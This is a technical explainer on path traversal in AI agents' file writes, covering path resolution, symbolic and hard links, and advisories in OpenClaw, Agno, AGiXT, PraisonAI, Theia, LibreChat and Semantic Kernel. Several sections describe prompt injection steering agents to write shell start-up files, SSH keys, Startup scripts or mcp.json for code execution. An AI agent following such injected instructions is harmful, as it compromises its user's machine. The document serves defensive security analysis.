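# Path traversal in files written by AI agents: symbolic links, archives and Windows path names

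## How a path becomes a file, and how agents write files

Path traversal is a security flaw in which a file name leads a program outside the directory it should stay in. The flaw has long affected web applications, FTP servers and archive tools. In the textbook case, a file name uses repeated `..` steps to get out of a folder of documents and reach the system's password file.

AI agents have brought path traversal into a new setting. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's output by opening files, running commands and saving code. Its developers usually want everything it writes to land inside one directory, the workspace, which for a coding agent is the project folder. So they add a containment check, which tests whether the requested path lies inside the workspace. Developers keep getting this check wrong, even though it looks like one line of code.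 *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many of the published attacks on coding agents to a single cause: a check approves a name, and a later step maps that name to a different object, such as the file behind a link.

### From path to file

A path such as `/home/sam/notes.txt` is more like a set of directions than a location. The kernel, the core of the operating system, follows it one component at a time. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes the procedure.

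The kernel first chooses a directory to search from. A path that begins with a slash is absolute, and the search begins at the root, the top of the file tree. Any other path is relative, and the search begins at the running program's working directory. A program inherits its working directory from the program that started it and can change it later. The name `notes.txt` therefore means `/work/a/notes.txt` to a program working in `/work/a` and `/home/sam/notes.txt` to one working in `/home/sam`.

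From there the kernel looks up each component in the directory it has reached so far. If the component is a directory, the kernel steps into it and goes on to the next; if it doesn't exist, the lookup fails. The component `.` stands for the directory itself and `..` for its parent. The root's `..` is the root itself, so extra `..` steps stay there and an attacker doesn't need to count them exactly. The last component follows the same rules, except that it may be missing, because the program may be about to create it.

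Along the way the kernel checks permissions. It compares the user ID of the process with the owner and group of each directory and file, and the superuser passes almost all of these checks. The workspace plays no part in any of this. It exists only in the agent's own software, and if that software hands the kernel a path to some other place where the user may write, the kernel will open it. (Windows works on similar lines but adds naming rules of its own.)

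The lookup ends at an inode, the record that a Unix-like system keeps for each stored file. A directory is essentially a table that pairs names with inode numbers. Two entries can have the same inode number, which gives the file a second name, called a hard link. As Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* explains, a hard link is indistinguishable from the original because both names refer to the file equally. Hard links can't refer to directories or to files on another file system.

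A symbolic link, by contrast, is a special type of file whose only content is another path. When the kernel encounters one during a lookup, it resolves the stored path and continues from there, following at most 40 links per lookup. Because a symbolic link stores a name rather than an inode number, it can point to a directory, to a different disk, or to a path that doesn't exist, in which case it is called a dangling link.

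Whether the kernel follows a symbolic link depends on the link's position in the path. Nearly all system calls follow a link that appears before the last component. When the link is the last component, deleting or renaming acts on the link itself, while opening normally opens the target. If `notes.txt` is a link, a program that opens it for writing will overwrite the target. If the target doesn't exist, a program trying to create `notes.txt` will ordinarily create the target instead. The program gets no indication that this has happened unless it checks.

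### Normalisation and canonicalisation

A containment check has to reduce a path to a plain form before comparing it with the workspace, and it can do this in two ways. Normalisation tidies the path as text, while canonicalisation uses the file system to follow all links and find the path's real location.

In *os.path*, Python's standard library module for handling paths, `normpath` simplifies a path without reading the disk. It collapses doubled slashes and removes each `..` along with the component before it, so `A/foo/../B` becomes `A/B`. `realpath` reads the disk and replaces each symbolic link with its target.

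Normalising a path as text and resolving it through the file system give the same answer unless the path contains a symbolic link. A user's report on Python's bug tracker gives the example `dog/../cupcake.txt`. As text, `dog` and `..` cancel, which leaves `cupcake.txt`. But if `dog` is a symbolic link to `fire/fly`, the operating system goes into `fire/fly`, steps up to `fire`, and opens `fire/cupcake.txt` instead. According to Python's documentation, normalising can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links.

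An example shows how this affects a containment check. Sam's machine has a workspace at `/work/a` and a home directory at `/home/sam`. The only link on the machine is `docs`, a symbolic link in the workspace that points to `/home/sam`. An agent's software receives four requested names, joins each to the workspace path with Python's `join`, and then either normalises or canonicalises the result.

| Requested name | Joined to `/work/a` | Normalised | Canonicalised |
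|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` |
| `../b/notes.txt` | `/work/a/../b/notes.txt` | `/work/b/notes.txt` | `/work/b/notes.txt` |
| `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` |
| `docs/notes.txt` | `/work/a/docs/notes.txt` | `/work/a/docs/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` |

A check might test whether the path begins with `/work/a/`. If it runs on the joined string, `../b/notes.txt` passes, because the string does begin that way, and the kernel then follows the `..` out of the workspace. Normalising the path before the check catches this. The absolute name can escape without `..`, because Python's `join` discards everything before an absolute segment, including the workspace. A programmer who relies on joining to keep names inside the workspace, without checking the result, therefore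 has no protection. The name `docs/notes.txt` passes the check both as joined and as normalised. Only canonicalisation shows that the write would land in Sam's home directory.

Normalising a path that combines a link with `..` can make an unsafe path look safe. The name `docs/../notes.txt` normalises to `/work/a/notes.txt`, which is inside the permitted directory, but the kernel follows the link `docs` to `/home/sam`, goes up one level and reaches `/home/notes.txt`. Software that checks the normalised path but opens the original name will therefore write to a file it never checked.

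Published advice is inconsistent. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software flaw, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its entry for path traversal, *CWE-22*, recommends canonicalising with a function such as `realpath`, but the entry's corrected Python example only normalises. The script joins the working directory and the requested name as strings, which keeps an absolute name underneath the directory, then calls `normpath` and checks how the result begins. This handles `..` and absolute names, but it would let `docs/notes.txt` through because `normpath` does not resolve symbolic links.

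Agents often create new files, and these paths are difficult to canonicalise because a file that doesn't exist yet has no real location to look up. By default, Python's `realpath` resolves as much of the path as it can and appends the rest unchanged. It does the same after other errors, such as "access denied", so the result may still contain links. The strict setting raises an error instead, even when a file is simply missing, which makes it awkward for a program that creates files. Python 3.14 added a third setting, `ALLOW_MISSING`, which tolerates missing files and reports every other error.

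Resolving a path to its canonical form does not reveal hard links. If `/work/a/log.txt` is a second name for a file in Sam's home directory, its canonical path is still `/work/a/log.txt`, because there is no redirection to follow. The inode records how many names a file has, so software can detect that others exist, but the count doesn't identify them. Commey describes a rule that protects a secrets file called `.env` but misses it under the hard-linked name `CHANGELOG.txt`. A canonical path is also reliable only at the moment of lookup, because another process can replace a directory with a link before the write (a check-to-use race).

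### What happens when an agent writes a file

A language model outputs text and has no access to a disk. Some of its output is tool calls, structured requests that each name an operation and its arguments. Ordinary software reads each request, carries it out and sends the result back to the model.

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for the file-editing interface of its Claude models, describes how the model and the developer's application divide the work. To create a file, the model emits the command `create` with two arguments: `path`, the new file's location, and `file_text`, its content. The application extracts both, writes the file and reports success or failure. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes much the same arrangement. The model emits operations that create, update or delete a file at a given path, with the changes written as a diff, a compact list of lines to add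 and remove. A program on the developer's side, the harness, applies the operations to the working directory.

In both designs the model writes the path as a string, and both companies leave it to the developer to check it. Anthropic advises developers to validate file paths against directory traversal; OpenAI tells them to do the same and to restrict edits to allowed directories. Anthropic's page includes sample code for making backups and for confirming that a replacement matches exactly one place in a file, but only one line of advice about the path. Each team that builds an agent on these interfaces therefore needs its own containment check, or one from a library, which probably helps explain why similar faults appear in products that share no code.

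The harness is a normal process running under the user's ID, so unless it is sandboxed, the kernel gives it the same access as the user's text editor. It can write to the project folder, but also to the user's shell configuration, SSH directory and saved documents. Many agents ask for the user's approval before risky operations, and some confine the commands they run, but the software behind these safeguards also has to determine where a path leads.

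### Where a bad path comes from

The best-known source is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in material the agent reads. A web page or a bug report might contain an instruction to save a certain line in a certain file, and the model may comply because it receives the page's content through the same channel as the user's requests.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight coding agents, which they left unnamed while the vendors worked on fixes. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the agents' code where they could. They distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker adds text to the user's input or the standing instructions, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in outside content that the model later reads. All eight agents had at least one route for indirect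 injection. Three put a listing of the workspace into every prompt, so an instruction hidden in a file name reached the model without anyone opening the file. Project rule files, which set an agent's behaviour, gave a more direct route, and all eight agents kept them in the workspace.

Model developers can make injection less likely to succeed. Commey reads the research as showing that attackers who adapt keep getting past these defenses, so the surrounding software must limit what an agent can do once it is following an attacker's instructions. For file writes, it seems right to assume that the agent is already compromised, and the containment check should treat every path as if an attacker had chosen it.

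A hostile repository or archive can cause files to be written in the wrong place without misleading the model. If a cloned project contains a symbolic link called `docs` that points to the user's home directory, the model's sensible request to update `docs/notes.txt` will write to `notes.txt` in the home directory. An archive contains its own file names, and the software that unpacks it uses those names even if the model has never seen them.

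Measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that developers had thought much less about symbolic links than about paths that are openly outside the workspace. Most of the agents would not write outside the workspace without asking the user, though one did. When the path went through a symbolic link inside the workspace, six of the seven agents with their own file tools mishandled it; the eighth agent worked through the terminal. These results date from September 2025, and vendors have changed their products since.

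A model can also get a path wrong without any attacker involved. It can write a relative path for the wrong working directory, include one `..` too many, or produce an absolute path that would have been right on another machine. The damage is usually an overwritten or misplaced file. A sound containment check stops these mistakes too.

### Why one stray write can run code

A write outside the workspace is often much more serious than lost or cluttered files, because a user's home directory contains many files that other programs run or use as configuration.

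Shell start-up files are the simplest case. The Bash shell runs the commands in `~/.bashrc` (the `~` stands for the home directory) whenever the user opens an interactive terminal, so a line an agent adds there will run the next time the user opens one. The file `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` lists the keys that may log in to the account over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. If an agent adds a key to this file, anyone with the matching private key can log in, provided the machine accepts SSH connections. Lee and colleagues note that, on Windows, the agent that wrote outside its workspace without approval could have added a script to the programs that start when a user logs in.

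Editor settings belong on the same list. Commey notes that editors run the tasks defined in `.vscode/tasks.json` when a folder opens, that agents run hooks from project settings, and that editors execute the interpreter of any Python virtual environment they find. In one agent that Lee and colleagues tested, the dangerous file was `mcp.json`, which configures connections under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications call external tools. The file holds the shell commands that start each tool server, and the agent did not restrict writes to it, so anyone who controlled a write could choose a command for the agent to run later.

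In all these cases the agent needs no permission to execute anything, because a different program later runs the text it writes, often outside the agent's sandbox. Lee and colleagues chained file writes with other weaknesses, several of them in how agents handle terminal commands, and ran arbitrary commands in five of the eight agents without any user action.

Some of these files, such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, are inside the workspace. One agent in the study also kept its own approval setting there, so a write that stayed inside the workspace could turn approvals off. A containment check can't prevent this, so there needs to be a separate rule about which workspace files an agent may change.

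### The weakness classes

Security advisories label flaws with CWE numbers, and three recur in cases like these. CWE-22 covers path traversal in general, where a program builds a path from external input, intends it to stay under a restricted directory, and fails to handle elements that lead outside it. CWE-23 is the narrower version for relative traversal with `..`, and CWE-36 is the one for absolute paths. The CWE-22 entry lists only one field of technology, AI and machine learning, where it rates the weakness "Often Prevalent".

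MITRE's *CWE-59* covers link following, in which a program opens a file by name without checking whether the name is a link to an unintended location. It covers symbolic links, hard links and their Windows equivalents. MITRE places CWE-22 and CWE-59 directly under the same broader class, the use of an incorrectly resolved name or reference, which is close to Commey's diagnosis. In September 2026, GCVE's *CWE-22* page, part of a public vulnerability database, listed 15,947 records, and GCVE's *CWE-59* page listed 2,224.

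CWE-61 is the subclass of CWE-59 for symbolic links on Unix-like systems, and it fits agents less well than its title suggests. MITRE's *CWE-61* defines it as a composite of several weaknesses that must all occur together, among them predictable file names, a race between processes and wrong permissions. This describes the classic attack on a shared machine, where one user plants a link in a temporary directory just before a privileged program writes there. A link in a cloned repository needs no race or faulty permissions because it arrives with the project. Two advisories on much the same fault can therefore carry different CWE numbers.

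## Relative and absolute paths in a tool call: the OpenClaw patch tool

In the simplest kind of path traversal, a tool call names a file outside the workspace and the software writes it there because it has no code to check the path against the workspace. This requires neither a symbolic link nor a race condition. Until February 2026, there was a flaw of this kind in the patch tool of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's machine and can take instructions through chat services such as Slack.

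### From the patch text to the disk

OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool can edit several files in one call. It takes a single string, whereas OpenAI's interface of the same name has a separate field for the path. The string contains header lines with the paths of the files to add, update, delete or move, and the changes are below them. A parser therefore has to extract the paths from text the model wrote.

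Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the fault on 3 February with a static analysis tool, which reads source code and traces where outside data can flow. *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026) describes how the program handles a path. The function `parsePatchText()` splits the patch into operations and stores each path as a string, which `resolvePatchPath()` turns into a full path. If the operator has configured a sandbox, `resolvePatchPath()` calls `assertSandboxPath()`, which raises an error when the path leads outside the sandbox's root directory. Otherwise it calls `resolvePathFromCwd()`, which returns a full path without checking it. The result passes straight to the functions that write and delete files in Node.js, the system that runs OpenClaw's JavaScript.

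The deleted lines in mbelinky's commit *security*, which fixed the fault, include the code of `resolvePathFromCwd()`. The function replaced a leading `~` with the home directory, then normalised the path if it was absolute and otherwise resolved it against the working directory. On Sam's machine, with the workspace at `/work/a`, three names would have led outside it: `../b/notes.txt`, `/home/sam/notes.txt` and `~/notes.txt`. The function resolved these paths correctly, but no later step checked whether the agent was allowed to write there.

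The security advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-R5FQ-947M-XM57* (2026), lists versions up to 2026.2.13 as affected when the patch tool is on and the agent runs without a sandbox. Outside Docker, which isolates programs in containers, agents normally ran without a sandbox. It is less clear how many installations had the tool on. Kennedy describes it as enabled by default, but the manual pages in OpenClaw's *fix(security): add optional workspace-only path guards for fs tools*, a commit made soon after the fix, list it as experimental, off by default and available only with OpenAI's models. Fewer installations were probably exposed than Kennedy's account suggests.

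The fault also has a CVE number, which identifies a particular flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-32060* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates it 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* gives it 8.7 on version 4.0. These scores measure how serious the fault is where it applies and don't reflect how many people had the tool switched on. An attacker needed some way to make the agent call the tool, such as a valid access token for its programming interface. The models often refused to output a path that led outside the workspace, but Kennedy found the refusals too inconsistent to serve as a security barrier.

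### The fix and its changing default

Kennedy reported the fault on 5 February, and OpenClaw released the fix on 14 February in version 2026.2.14. The main change is that, without a sandbox, `resolvePatchPath()` now calls the existing `assertSandboxPath()` on the path, with the working directory as the root. The commit adds tests that a patch fails if it uses `..` to leave the directory, names an absolute path outside it, or updates a link that points outside it. An absolute path inside the directory still works, which matters because models often write full paths.

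The first version of the fix rejected every symbolic link. The follow-up commit accepts links that point to another location inside the workspace. It goes through the path one component at a time and canonicalises each link it finds.

Judging from its code, that commit left gaps. For deletions, it compares only the text of the path, presumably because deleting a link leaves its target alone. But a directory earlier in the path may also be a link. If `docs` is a link to Sam's home directory, deleting `docs/notes.txt` deletes Sam's file. Dangling links are also a problem, because canonicalisation fails when the target doesn't exist. The code then falls back on the link's own location, which is inside the workspace, and the write can create the target outside. The current manual page, OpenClaw's *apply_patch tool*, gives stricter rules for new files in a confined workspace: nothing may exist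 yet at the destination, and none of the directories leading to it may be links.

The follow-up commit also made the check optional, under a setting called `workspaceOnly`, whose default has changed over time. In the commit's code, the check ran only if the operator turned it on, although a comment in the same commit gave the default as on. When the advisory was published on 19 February, the default was on, and the advisory described turning it off as an intentional opt-out that could allow writes outside the workspace again. OpenClaw's manual kept that default for a time, even after the patch tool was enabled for every model. The current page gives the default as off when the agent runs directly on the host machine. A user who installs OpenClaw and changes nothing may therefore get the behaviour that the advisory treated as a fault, unless a session's permission mode or a required root directory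 confines the tool.

There is a case for that choice, because OpenClaw's ordinary `write` and `edit` tools had no workspace restriction by default even when the patch tool did, and an agent with a shell can write wherever its user can. According to the advisory, the practical impact depends on who can trigger the tool and whether the operator expected containment. But an operator who read the February advisory, upgraded and relied on the new default would need to notice that it had changed back.

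Two more advisories followed in March 2026. OSV's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026) describes nearly the reverse of the original fault. With a sandbox on, `apply_patch` skipped the workspace check that the other file tools made, so it could write outside the workspace to any writable directory the operator had mounted in the sandbox. The advisory gives this a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.8, and version 2026.2.23 fixes it. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) covers hard links inside the workspace that referred to files outside it. Canonicalisation can't reveal that such a link refers to an outside file.

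### Joining a base directory to an absolute path

Software that confines an agent usually begins by joining the workspace path to the requested name. If the name is absolute, the result depends on the language and the function.

As the earlier example showed, Python's `os.path.join` drops the base when the path joined to it is absolute. One user expected the function to handle stray slashes and reported this behaviour to the Python documentation list as a bug. TJG replied in the thread, *Found a bug in the os.path.join function*, that the documentation states the behaviour explicitly. The `joinpath` method in `pathlib`, Python's newer path library, also drops the base.

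Node.js has two functions that can combine the workspace path with a requested name. *To Resolve or To Join?* explains that `path.join` concatenates the segments and normalises the result, so an absolute name ends up under the workspace. `path.resolve` works from right to left and stops once it has an absolute path, so it ignores the workspace path if the requested name is absolute.

| Name joined to `/work/a` | Python `os.path.join` | Node `path.join` | Node `path.resolve` |
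|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` |
| `../b/notes.txt` | `/work/a/../b/notes.txt` | `/work/b/notes.txt` | `/work/b/notes.txt` |
| `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/work/a/home/sam/notes.txt` | `/home/sam/notes.txt` |
| `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/work/a/notes.txt` | `/work/a/notes.txt` |

A relative name with `..` escapes in all three. Only Node's `path.join` keeps an absolute name inside, but it mangles an absolute name that already pointed inside, as the last row shows. Switching to `path.resolve` fixes this but also accepts every other absolute name. Translating a tool from JavaScript to Python can have the same effect, because the two `join` functions look interchangeable.

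### Four other products without a working check

Between January and August 2026, researchers reported similar faults in four other agent products. For reasons that vary by product, these products did not compare the paths at all in the affected calls, whereas the MCP Filesystem server compared them incorrectly.

Agno, a Python framework for building agents, has a `PythonTools` toolkit that lets an agent save, read and run Python files under a base directory. Raza (2026, *Agno's PythonTools*) told the company on 7 January that the toolkit built each path with `self.base_dir.joinpath(file_name)` and never checked the result. One of the affected functions runs the file it finds, so a bad file name could lead to code execution without another program having to open the file later.

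Agno released a fix the next day, in version 2.3.24. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76832*, a guide for operators, the toolkit now resolves the joined path and calls `relative_to`, a Python method that fails unless the path is under the base directory. The model gets an error message instead of the file. Developers can turn this check off with `restrict_to_base_dir=False`, which restores the fault.

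The CVE number came only on 19 August, more than seven months after the fix. Until then, a scanner that matches installed packages against CVE numbers would have missed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in its assessment of 20 August, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026). HOL also warns that other functions in the toolkit run whatever Python code the model writes, with the user's full privileges. If an agent has those functions, the path check will catch mistakes but won't stop an attacker.

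AGiXT, a server for running agents, passed file names through a function called `safe_join()`. OSV's *GHSA-5gfj-64gh-mgmw* (2026) reproduces the line that matters:

`new_path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(self.WORKING_DIRECTORY, *paths.split("/")))`

`safe_join()` splits the requested name at its slashes, joins the pieces to the working directory and normalises the result. On a Unix-like system, the split makes absolute names harmless. `/home/sam/notes.txt` becomes pieces such as `home` and `sam`, none of which is absolute, so Python keeps the working directory at the start of the path. But any `..` survives the split, and `normpath` then applies it, which can produce a path outside the workspace. The function never checks the normalised path against the workspace path. Its name probably made this harder to spot, since a programmer who sees a call to `safe_join()` has little reason to read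 its code.

Anyone with a valid key for an AGiXT server could send it a file command without going through a model, and read, overwrite or delete files on the machine. The advisory, dated 8 April 2026, gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8. It affects versions up to 1.9.1 and is fixed in 1.9.2.

PraisonAI, a Python framework for running several agents together, did compare the path with the workspace, but it skipped the comparison if nobody had set a workspace. Programmers call this failing open, because the software allows an operation when it can't complete the check. Corgea's *PraisonAI has an Arbitrary File Write in Python API* (GHSA-hvhp-v2gc-268q) lists versions up to 4.6.37 as affected. According to the reporter, the workspace was never set in production, so text hidden in a web page could lead an agent to write to a path that the page supplied.

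The maintainers fixed this by using the current working directory when no workspace is set. This is a reasonable default, but it makes the workspace depend on where the program starts. If a user launches the agent from `/home/sam`, the whole home directory becomes the workspace, including the SSH keys and the shell start-up files.

They changed only the tool that writes files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3512* (2026), published on 23 July with a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.3, covers the same fault in the tools that read and edit files. The official examples set a workspace first, so developers who copied them had a working check. Version 4.6.59 fixes the remaining tools.

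PraisonAI had related faults in other features. GitHub's *GHSA-JFXC-V5G9-38XR* (April 2026) describes a feature that joined the workspace to a target path without checking the result. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61432* describes one that put the workspace in front of relative paths but let absolute paths through unchanged. Apparently each feature had its own path code, so fixing one did not fix the others.

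*Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write* (zenniskayy, 2026) reported on 24 July that Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, already had a resolver that rejects `..` and a separate function that checks whether a path is in the workspace. But five of the tools an agent uses to change files called an older resolver in the same file, which makes neither check.

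Theia handles paths as URIs, the format of web addresses, and its normalisation keeps a leading `..`. The server side of the program therefore received a path that still contained the `..`, converted it to a file path and let the operating system resolve it. The functions that write and delete files did not check the path themselves. In agent mode Theia applies changes without a confirmation dialog, so the user could not see the destination first. One of the tools also treats a write with empty content as a deletion, so the fault could remove files as well as overwrite them.

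Theia has since fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026), published on 31 August with a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, lists versions from 1.73.0 up to but not including 1.75.0 as affected. It also lists absolute paths and paths beginning with `~` as names that could escape.

In the July report, zenniskayy recommended that the five tools call the stricter functions and that Theia repeat the check in the code that writes or deletes the file. With the second check, a tool added later with the wrong resolver would produce an error instead of writing a file in the user's home directory.

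## Files copied out of a code sandbox: LibreChat and Semantic Kernel

OpenClaw's patch tool wrote directly to its user's disk. Many agents also run code written by the model, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet or draw a chart. Developers usually run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own file system, often a container on another machine. Changes the code makes to files there don't affect the host machine's files.

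The user still wants the chart, so a program on the host fetches the file and saves it. That program runs outside the sandbox, with the host's permissions. An attacker who can influence where it saves the file can write to the host even when the sandbox works as designed. This happened in two products in early 2026. In LibreChat, the sandbox supplied part of the destination path, and in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, the model supplied all of it.

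### LibreChat: a file name from the sandbox

LibreChat is an open-source chat application, modelled on ChatGPT, that organisations can run on their own servers. When a user's request requires running code, the model calls a tool named `execute_code`. A sandbox service runs the code and returns the files it generated, each with a `name` field. The LibreChat server joins that name to a path on its own disk and saves the contents with `fs.writeFileSync()`, a Node.js function that writes to whatever path it receives.

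Before version 0.8.4, the server did not clean or check the file name anywhere on this route. If it kept its files in `/srv/uploads`, a file named `../notes.txt` would be written to `/srv/notes.txt`. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *LibreChat Affected by Arbitrary File Write via `execute_code` Artifact Filename Traversal* (2026), describes the result as an arbitrary file write with the permissions of the LibreChat server. The record's example file name leads to `app/client/dist`, which appears to be where LibreChat keeps the web pages it serves. By replacing the scripts there, an attacker could presumably run code in other users' browsers.

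The sandbox service also reports files in subfolders, with names such as `a/b/file.txt`, so the field holds a relative path. It can therefore contain the slashes that a traversal needs, which a single Linux file name can't. The record has no explanation of how code in the sandbox gets `..` into the field.

Any user who could trigger `execute_code` could attempt the attack. On a shared server, the attacker may be an ordinary account holder who asks the model for a suitable program, without needing prompt injection. A LibreChat user may have no other access to the server, whereas the user of a coding agent normally owns the machine it runs on.

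The fault affected only servers using the local file strategy, in which LibreChat stores files on its own disk. With cloud object storage, a file's name is typically just a key, and no kernel resolves `..` in it as a parent directory. But local storage is the default, so an operator who had never changed the setting was exposed.

MITRE's record, published on 7 April 2026, gives the fault a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.3 (medium). That looks low for a flaw that lets a user write files anywhere the server can. The score is based on high attack complexity and no effect on confidentiality or availability. Changing only the complexity to low raises it to 7.7. The availability rating is also debatable, since a user who can overwrite the server's files can probably stop it from working. CISA's assessment in the same record notes a public proof of concept and rates the technical impact as partial.

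OSV's *CVE-2026-34371* (2026) lists affected versions back to 0.0.1 only because nobody recorded when the fault entered the code, so some early versions may not have had it. LibreChat's release notes for 0.8.4 mention more than 30 security fixes and strongly recommend the update, but they don't name this fault. Operators who relied on the notes to decide what to install would have seen only the general warning.

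*CVE-2024-11170 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an earlier path traversal vulnerability in the LibreChat component that receives uploaded files. Version 0.7.6 fixed it. Web developers have long known to distrust the names of uploaded files. The risk in a sandbox service's reply is easier to overlook because the reply comes from another part of the same system, even though code written at a user's request may have determined its contents.

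### Semantic Kernel: a destination chosen by the model

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its `SessionsPythonPlugin` runs Python code in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, which are sandboxes in Microsoft's cloud. The plugin also has functions that run on the host and move files in and out of the sandbox. Microsoft (2026) published its account of the fault, CVE-2026-25592, on 7 May, three months after the advisory.

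In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, `DownloadFileAsync` fetches a file and saves it on the host at the path given by its `localFilePath` parameter. The function had the `[KernelFunction]` attribute, by accident according to Microsoft. This attribute tells the framework to offer a function to the model as a tool, with a description of its parameters. The model could therefore call `DownloadFileAsync` and set `localFilePath` itself, and the function passed that path to `File.WriteAllBytes()` without checking it.

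The attribute didn't change the function's code, but it let the model supply the arguments. Developers usually pass `DownloadFileAsync` a path that is constant or computed by the program, whereas the model passes generated text, which a prompt injection can influence. The parameter description requires a string but doesn't specify which strings are safe. As a result, a helper that was reasonable for developers to use gave outsiders a way to write files.

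Microsoft's example attack takes two tool calls. Injected instructions first lead the agent to create a script inside the sandbox, where it cannot harm the host. They then lead the agent to download the script into the host's Windows Startup folder, and Windows runs it the next time the user signs in. The attacker does not need to break out of the container because the host fetches the file.

The upload function in both the .NET and Python versions accepted any path on the host. An injected instruction could therefore make the model upload an SSH key or other credentials to the sandbox, where code written by the model could read them.

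Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled. This includes parameters that aren't paths. In CVE-2026-26030, a second flaw described in the same account, a search tool inserted a model-supplied value, such as a city name, into a line of Python and executed that line.

### The fix, the scores and the version numbers

The main fix for CVE-2026-25592 was to remove the attribute. This hides `DownloadFileAsync` from the model, so an injected instruction can't make the model call it. Developers can still call the function from their own code, and Microsoft added a method for them that checks the destination against a list of permitted directories. Microsoft also added similar protection for uploads and describes it as opt-in.

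Microsoft says the new method canonicalises the path with `Path.GetFullPath()`, but that function only normalises the path and doesn't follow symbolic links. A link inside a permitted directory could still redirect a write unless other code prevents it. Removing the attribute is the stronger protection of the two, though a developer can undo it by writing a new tool that takes a path from the model and passes it to the download function.

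For teams that couldn't upgrade, the advisory recommends a function invocation filter, which is code that the framework runs around each tool call. The filter should inspect every call to `DownloadFileAsync` or `UploadFileAsync` and allow it only if `localFilePath` is on an allow-list. Each team has to write this filter itself, and a short list of exact file paths would be easier to get right than a rule about directories.

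Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), a copy of the CVE record as it stood on 6 February, gives a severity score of 10, the maximum. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) gives 9.9 for the same set of ratings. The CVSS 3.1 formula produces GitLab's figure. The ratings give about 3.1 for exploitability and 6.0 for impact, and their sum, multiplied by 1.08 and rounded up, is 9.9. The attack would score 10 if it required no privileges, but both databases list low privileges as a requirement. The difference has no practical importance, since both scores are critical.

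The disagreement about which version fixed the fault matters more. Lutra Security's copy of the original record lists version 1.70.0 of the .NET package as the fix. The revised advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) reproduces as updated on 20 February, lists 1.71.0, and Microsoft also treats all earlier versions as vulnerable. A team that upgraded to 1.70.0 after reading the original record would have needed to upgrade again.

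The advisory's text covers only .NET, but its machine-readable part also lists the Python package, with a fix in version 1.39.3. This is probably because of the upload function, since Microsoft describes the exposed download function as a .NET problem. Python users are better off with at least 1.39.4 in any case, because that version fixes the search flaw.

### Earlier faults in docker cp and kubectl cp

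The same copying step had caused a vulnerability years earlier in Docker, whose `docker cp` command copies files between the host and a container. Sarai (2019) disclosed in *CVE-2018-15664* on 28 May 2019 that an attacker could redirect the copy with a symbolic link. No released version of Docker had a fix at the time, though Sarai had submitted a patch.

The fault was a check-to-use race. After Docker resolved the requested path within the container's files, but before it used the result, a process in the container could replace part of the path with a symbolic link. Docker, which has root privileges on the host, would then follow the link to a file on the host. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2018-15664*, an attacker who had taken over a container could read or write arbitrary host files when an administrator copied files into or out of the container.

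GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2018-15664* (2019) attributes the fault to how Docker copied files. Docker neither froze the container's file system first nor worked from inside a chroot, which makes one directory the root for a process. If the chroot had been set to the container's top directory, an absolute link would have led to another place in the container.

Dave Baker, commenting in Red Hat's *CVE-2018-15664 docker* (2019), tried Sarai's demonstration of the read attack and won the race about 1% of the time. A service that copies files after every run of model-written code would give an attacker many more chances than an administrator who copies a file now and then. At 1% per copy, if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 copies is about 63%. Baker worked around the problem by stopping the container before copying, which leaves no process running to swap the link.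 Docker's developers had merged a fix by 4 June.

`kubectl cp` does a similar job for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It copies files out by running the archive program `tar` inside the container and unpacking the resulting archive on the user's machine. In CVE-2019-1002101, an attacker who controlled the container could replace `tar` with a malicious version that produced an archive containing links. These links could make `kubectl` write outside the folder the user had chosen.

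In both commands, a person on the host typed the destination, but the container could still affect the outcome through links inside it or the archive it sent. A host that copies files out therefore has to control how it reads them as well as where it puts them. Transferring each file's contents separately, as plain bytes, avoids both problems on the receiving side, provided the sandbox's file service can't follow a link to the host's files.

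### Letting the host choose the name

LibreChat's fault is simple to fix in principle. The host can generate an identifier, save the file under it in a directory the host selects, and keep the sandbox's name for the file only as a label in a database. A user can still see `report.csv` on the screen and download the file under that name. The host never passes the label to its file system as a path, even if the label is `../../notes.txt`.

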